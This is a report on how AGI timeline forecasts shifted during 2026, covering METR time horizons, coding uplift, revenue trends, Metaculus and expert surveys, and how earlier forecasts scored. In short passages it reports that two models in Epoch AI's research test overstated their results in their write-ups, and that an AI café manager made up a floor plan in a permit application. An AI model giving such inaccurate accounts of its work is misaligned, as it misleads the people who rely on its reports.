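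Wiblin reviewed the change in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July, and found no breakthrough behind it. Models still could not keep learning on the job, which many people had considered a major obstacle. As far as he could tell, more training had made mistakes rare enough that handing a model a well-specified task was now quicker than doing it oneself.

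### Longer tasks than Cotra expected

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth had recently been faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

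Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. From there, Cotra's median forecast implied that horizons would double only once in the next ten months. She gave up the forecast in March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

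Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much for tasks that long. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a month of programming divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller projects. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might plan the work and hand out the pieces, and together they could make progress on a project of any size. She did not expect this to work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

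METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week of forty hours is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well short of her guess in March. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

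Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold annual growth and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. Kokotajlo had also worried about such a slowdown in 2025. It had not appeared by November 2026.

### Easy-to-check work

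Ryan Greenblatt became less confident of early dates after GPT-5 but reversed himself in the spring. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Greenblatt had set AIs to work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of it. The projects suited them because an AI can write its own tests, run them and keep repairing whatever fails, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the result. For work of this kind that needs few new ideas, he put the 50% horizon between a month and several years, which is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times he had expected.

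Greenblatt also gave the AI a machine-learning problem that people had already optimised heavily. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by tweaking, because it was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks such judgement comes largely from pretraining and improves much more slowly than the ability to carry out a task. But he expected unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that year.

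Greenblatt also forecasts a milestone of Cotra's called *parity*, which AI research reaches when a company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. If parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt expects AI that beats the top experts at nearly everything about 1.75 years later, although his medians for the two events are about 3.5 years apart. The medians are further apart because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and those chances add up.

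### The Automated Coder moves to 2028

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years of work to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. He made the second change because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and it accounts for nearly a third of the total saving in this simple calculation.

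Wiblin quotes a personal view that Paul Christiano, who now works on AI for the US government, gave in March. Christiano placed events at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021, near the fast end of what he had expected. He no longer saw strong quantitative evidence that transformative AI was far off. He thought its arrival in one to four years would fit existing trends, and said people were "flying blind". Cotra likewise knew of no solid trend that ruled out fully automated AI research in 2026, though she gave it only a 10% chance.

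By July, Wiblin's forecasts had moved about a year earlier, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He would still be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2026, but he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also thought there was a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Before | After |
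|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | over 100 hours (March) |
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | about 15% | just under 30% (spring) |
| Kokotajlo | Median for an Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 (April) |
| Lifland | Median for an Automated Coder | 2032 | mid-2030 (April) |
| Wiblin | AGI | – | about a year earlier (July) |
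| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | likely in 2027 (November) |

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also stopped relying on time horizons alone, because the horizon an Automated Coder needs and the shape of the trend were both still guesses. It now gave the most weight to coding uplift.

An AI that doesn't speed up engineers at all has an uplift of 1, so the useful part is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this part doubles at a constant rate:

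**months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months.

Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the extra speed starts at 0.2 and needs about 6.6 doublings:

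5 × log₂(19 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 33 months.

The date is then May 2029. The next table changes the inputs further.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
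| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | spring 2030 |

Present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, which probably implies a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo settled on 2 and treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value.

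The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys. Over seven months, uplift rose from 1.25 with one model to 4 with a later one, Mythos Preview. The extra speed therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's slower estimates.

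If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion, the estimated doubling time is still correct. But the first survey took the median of 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the second took a geometric mean, so some of the measured growth may come from the change of method. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and its wording. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

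### Extrapolating revenue

The group's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was about a year's progress. A forecaster who extends this relationship has to guess the leading company's revenue when it first gets an Automated Coder.

Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $47 billion in May 2026. If we assume, purely for illustration, that annualised revenue of $1 trillion corresponds to an Automated Coder, tenfold annual growth would reach that level in 16 months and fivefold growth in 23. The AI Futures Project expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold as its median.

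Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful. Over the five and a half months before Wiblin's review, Anthropic's revenue had grown fast enough to multiply by 85 in a year. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December, although older chips normally get cheaper. Redwood Research had found that AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share was not rising as tasks got longer. That removed one of Wiblin's reasons for expecting later dates, since he had feared that the models' long reasoning would make them too expensive.

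But revenue also rises when a company charges more or gives customers a larger share of its chips, and neither makes a model better at coding. Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs and all the methods use the same projection of effective compute. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, though Lifland had seen those from the simple uplift model. The group admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

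A comparison with *AI 2027* gave somewhat earlier dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was going about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August the group put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Coding uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the forecasters now thought they had overestimated it at the start.

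### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

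Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast.

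Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80%. Whether unreleased models are counted also makes a large difference. Wiblin had argued in July, from public information, that Mythos was simply a much bigger model, which seemed to bring six months of progress in three before the old pace returned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could still make that case, but thinks the internal models rule it out. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. One possible cause, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning.

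If AI really had doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two, because researchers speed up only the part of effective compute's growth that comes from better methods (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Methods would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth if they normally supply half of it, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three.

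Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. With compute fixed, methods then improve two to three times as fast only if labour increases four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and they had been using them up faster for months. Her final guess was an uplift of about 10, as if every researcher had ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

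### The forecasts of November 2026

In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Within five days of METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with new forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over from a company's human researchers. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

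| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speedup of software research grows with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks continue their trend | late 2027 |
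| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The group got it by keeping only the simulated futures that resembled what METR had reported, fewer than 4% of those the model produced. A model whose simulations so rarely matched the reported results may be wrong in other ways, and the group had not yet worked out why it failed. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. The other methods don't use the full model, but nearly all of them rely on data about one company, and several extend a trend that is only months old. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

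### Tests of AI as a researcher

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. Companies also probably hand over the easiest work first, so the last tenth could take years even after such rapid growth.

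An earlier experiment at Anthropic has a similar weakness. An AI judge rated Mythos's suggested research direction better than the staff's choice 64% of the time, but this covered only cases where the staff already believed they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20%.

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent one.

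The test shows that these models were far from replacing a good researcher who has an original idea, but it covers only one method, whose human inventors were selected because they had succeeded. Many researchers look for better training methods and few find one worth publishing, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed.

Anthropic's 26% and Epoch AI's 15% can both be accurate, because most AI research is not invention. Greenblatt believes that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a great deal. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it found a substantial improvement on tasks that software can check.

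### Work that software cannot mark

Most jobs lack the quick, clear feedback that makes reinforcement learning effective. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up in the same way. METR's November measurements fit this concern, since the models that could finish a week of software work still fell short of people on tasks that required judgement.

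Wiblin looked for evidence from whole businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real settings, had put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied for permission to put tables outside, though it made up the floor plan in the application. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no way to cook them. Two months after opening, the café had $2,000 left of its $18,000. The shop lost $30,000 in three months, mostly to rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence. The AI managers' lack of attention to long-term strategy is stronger evidence.

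In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, compared with $1,000 a year earlier. The test's designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000. Another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, gives models a month's worth of messy office work, and the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin concluded that AI was clearly getting better at messy work. He knew of no measurement that could show whether the gap between its performance on messy and tidy tasks was narrowing or widening, and he considered this one of the most important open questions for forecasting.

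The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent then matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Agents are therefore improving very quickly on at least some paid work that is not just programming, which weakens the case for a long delay. But the best agent still failed on more than half the projects, and freelance projects come with a brief and a defined product, while many jobs do not.

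Epoch AI also tried the newest models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer who has to check and redo the work may save some time but still needs the employee.

### When researchers are cheap and chips are scarce

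Even a perfect AI researcher would have to wait for experiments to run. Wiblin describes a pessimistic case in which Anthropic automates all its staff but progress only doubles in speed, because the company has no more chips than before. Its staff had already grown from tens to thousands without a comparable jump in progress. A researcher also told him that some tasks that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon. Better tools had made researchers hundreds of times more productive on those tasks, but the field as a whole had progressed at roughly the same pace because the problems got harder.

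The amount of code written is an especially poor measure of research progress. By mid-2026 Anthropic's staff were each producing about eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. A commenter on a post about this by Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's study of task lengths, described a product team that can now test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. If researchers originally spent half their time coding and the rest of their work could not be sped up, instant coding would only double their pace.

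Cotra's calculation shows how much this bottleneck matters. If labour and compute are equally important, ten times as much labour makes methods improve 3.2 times as fast. If labour has only half that weight, the pace rises with the fourth root of labour, and the same increase makes methods improve 1.8 times as fast. Improving methods 2.5 times as fast would then take about 39 times as much labour, far more than the increase that even Anthropic's staff report.

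A strong bottleneck is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI had caused most of a doubling, so either chips limit research less than the pessimists think or METR gave AI too much credit. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A bottleneck could also appear later. Wiblin expects that by 2030 the AI industry will use so much of the world's chip and memory output that it can no longer grow by taking supply from other products.

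### After the research, and if somebody slows it down

Fast progress in research would not by itself make AI transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work.

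A hospital, for example, may have software that reads scans better than its doctors and still need years to settle who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and reorganise its departments. On this view, someone could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect Cotra's original event, a world economy growing ten times as fast, much later. The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly because it expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that can do nearly all mental work and speed up the building of chips and robots, which would make growth depend less on how fast existing organisations adapt. Companies' rapidly growing spending on AI is only weak evidence against very slow adoption, because buying a tool is much easier than reorganising around it.

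People may also slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's dates have excluded this possibility since August. Before then, some of its forecasters already excluded it and others had hardly considered it. Greenblatt's dates mostly exclude aggressive policies to slow AI but account for ordinary regulation.

A reader has to account for the probability of a slowdown to turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, so her median is after 2027, even though her conditional median falls by the end of 2027.

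The chance of a slowdown is no longer negligible. By July more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a call for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in November because they thought companies were not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. People who believe the early dates are more likely to act on them. If companies then stop for a year, a missed date in 2027 will not show whether the conditional forecast was wrong.

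## 2020 to December 2026: which forecasts moved and how they scored

The people who moved their forecasts to earlier dates in 2026 mostly follow AI progress full time, and many of them read and cite each other. Much larger groups have also moved to earlier dates since 2020, by very different amounts. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 to 2030. AI researchers' median moved 14 years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts still gave dates around 2050.

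### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, has had two questions about AGI open since 2020. Anthony (2020) asked about the easier of the two events in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, a single system has to do several things a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from pictures, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

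Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a harder test. The requirements include passing for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the system, and controlling a robot that assembles a model car. An AI that could do all office work but not handle small parts would fail.

The table gives the medians for both questions. Several dates in the first column are approximate. The 2020 figure is the least reliable because it comes from Longterm Wiki, a website that collects other people's estimates.

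| Time of forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | – |
| About 2022 | – | October 2042 | – |
| About a year later | – | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – | 1,499 |
| Mid-2025 | – | February 2027 | 1,645 |
| September 2025 | – | April 2027 | 1,675 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | October 2027 | about 1,800 and 1,700 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
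| Spring 2026 | – | June 2028 | about 1,700 |
| Summer 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | about 1,900 and 1,800 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | – | about 1,900 |

The Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030 in both February 2025 and November 2026, but forecasters' opinions changed between those dates. In February 2025, they gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If they had learned only that it had not arrived by October 2026, they would have removed the first quarter of their distribution, and the new median would have been the date by which they had originally given 62.5%, around 2033 or 2034. The November 2026 median was therefore three or four years earlier than the passage of time alone would have produced.

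The same calculation shows that the 2025 move to later dates was also more than an effect of time passing. By October 2025, perhaps a tenth of the February distribution fell on dates that had already passed. Excluding those dates would have moved the median to about 2031, but the actual median was October 2033.

Median forecasts for the arrival of weakly general AI moved later for three years, partly because forecasters had expected it so soon. Anyone who had predicted January 2026, for example, had to choose a new date when that month passed. The Metaculus median had reached June 2028 by the spring of 2026, and then it moved earlier again.

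These forecasts fit together only loosely. In the summer of 2026, 357 people on Metaculus forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, and their median was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for ordinary general AI. Some of the mismatch may arise because medians don't add up exactly and different people answered each question, but a careful forecaster would be unlikely to expect superintelligence before general AI.

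Metaculus forecasters also don't equate AGI with transformative AI, the event in Cotra's report. Among the 35 people who forecast world economic growth five years after AGI, the median was 7.4% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires about 32%. The 2030 date from Metaculus is therefore a forecast for AGI, not for transformative AI as Cotra defines it.

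### Researchers and the expert panel

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It kept almost all the questions the same between 2016 and 2022, but a 2019 survey by other researchers used different definitions, so the dates from that survey do not belong in the same series.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results of the most recent round, in December 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

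The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute says it asks over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for new forecasts every month. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, so the panel is much broader than the AI Impacts surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth round, held from April to May 2026. In that round, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human professionals. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists,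 and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median date | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | Nearly identical questions, same two conferences |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | Same HLMI wording, six venues |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | Famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | Different event |
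| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | panel of over 300 | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | New question and participants |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | panel of 60 | AGI for non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | New question and participants |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes its forecast look earlier than it is. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall probability is therefore about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% somewhere around 2057.

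That is later than the date AI researchers gave in 2023, even though the panel answered two and a half years later and its event requires no physical work. It is also 27 years later than the Metaculus median. The definitions differ, but a harder definition can't easily explain the second gap, since the Metaculus question includes a robotics requirement. The choice of participants probably matters more. People forecast AGI on Metaculus because the subject interests them, whereas the institute recruited its panel to cover several professions.

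The wording may also push the panel's dates later. Panellists predict when most of their colleagues will agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects the others to be slow to agree should give a later date than their own estimate of when AGI will arrive. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first results after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers to a question in this format. titotal, who had criticised the *AI 2027* forecast, published a full explanation of the error.

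Surveys of researchers may be skewed by who responds. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded, and researchers who find AGI interesting or alarming may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes steps to reduce this bias and points out that a survey 50% larger had a response rate of 4%. If similar people respond each time, low response rates are a bigger problem for the forecast date than for how much it changes between rounds.

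### Who moved and when

The fastest early revision was on Metaculus, where the median for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years earlier within about a year. Cotra moved her median ten years earlier in 2022. AI researchers had barely changed their date by the summer of 2022, but by the autumn of 2023 they had moved it 13 years earlier. They lagged by about a year, though part of that delay comes from how rarely they are surveyed.

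Superforecasters started much lower, giving AGI a 13% chance by 2070 in the 2022 tournament. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave it an 80% chance by 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives by then, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The newer question covers only non-physical work, which makes its definition of AGI easier to meet, but that probably doesn't explain all of a threefold increase for a deadline 23 years earlier.

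*AI 2027*'s forecasters and Metaculus both moved their dates later in 2025. Lifland's median for AI that beats experts at nearly all mental work went from 2031 to 2035 between April and November. The Metaculus median for general AI moved later by three and a half years between February and October. Both medians moved earlier again in 2026. The researcher survey had no round between those two shifts, so nobody can tell whether researchers also changed their minds twice.

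The close match with Metaculus doesn't independently confirm the individual forecasts. Metaculus forecasters read the same posts and see the same model releases as the individual forecasters, so a persuasive argument can shift both groups' forecasts at once. In November 2026, for example, the Metaculus page for general AI listed the AI Futures Project's latest post among the main factors behind the forecast.

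80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five types of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but it considered none of the forecasts especially reliable. Their agreement on the direction is therefore fairly good evidence that something changed, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive in any particular year.

### Eighteen months of short-term forecasts

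In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts about the previous 18 months with what had happened, since nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2035 yet. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

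| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
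| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, because he thought original insight would be much harder than difficult exercises with known answers.

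He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also took low benchmark scores to mean little progress. In the early stages, going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a high score than it looks.

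Comparing a median with the outcome is easy to understand, but it ignores how much uncertainty the forecaster expressed. The outcome fell within Todd's stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and progress was faster than his range allowed for the other two. His forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd's timing also favours finding forecasts that were too low. By October, AI may already have passed a low forecast for December 2026, which proves it wrong. A forecast that is too high can't be counted as a miss until the deadline, because AI could still reach it. The timing doesn't explain a forecast of 32% for a benchmark that reached 94%, but it makes the errors overall look more one-sided than they may turn out to be at the end of the year.

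The misses are also not independent. If reasoning models made AI better at both mathematics and programming, failing to anticipate this could have caused the forecast errors on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, so the five wrong forecasts may reflect only one or two separate mistakes.

Some other forecasts did not look too cautious as of May 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024. They expected AI to close most of the gap with the best human result on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, by the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) called this bullish. By May, OpenAI's o4-mini had beaten the median human expert when it had 32 hours to work, but that is a much lower standard than the best human result.

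Famous predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 of the most prominent public ones. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong, including that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fifth, which it marked as correct, was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site counts a late event as a miss, whereas Todd considers how late it was, so company leaders can look nearly right in Todd's record and badly wrong on the site. The site also picks the boldest claims, which are more likely to fail.

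### The 2022 tournament's record

The tournament's AI forecasts were made before ChatGPT, so the forecasters had to anticipate a much larger change. In 2025, the organisers scored the forecasts by how much probability each group had given to what happened. Across three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of just under 10%, and AI experts about 25%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%.

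Unlike a comparison of medians, this method gives forecasters credit for admitting uncertainty. Its main weakness here is that there were only four questions, and an outcome given a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. All four questions concerned what language models could do, and two were tests of mathematics, so forecasters who underestimated language models were bound to do badly on all of them.

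The tournament's spending forecasts support the same conclusion. Hadshar found it striking that some were already wrong by 2023, even though forecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. GPT-4, for example, cost more than the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost.

Such errors should lower a reader's confidence in the same group's very low probabilities for transformative AI. They don't show what the correct probabilities are, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that the economy will change slowly.

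### How the AI 2027 scenario compares with events

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for its authors to compare it with events. They use the scenario as a clock:

**pace = months the scenario took to reach today's level ÷ months that actually passed**

If annual revenue quadruples in 12 months in the scenario but takes 16 months in reality, the pace on that measure is 75%. The overall pace is the average over several measures, such as benchmark scores, revenue, compute and how much AI speeds up software research.

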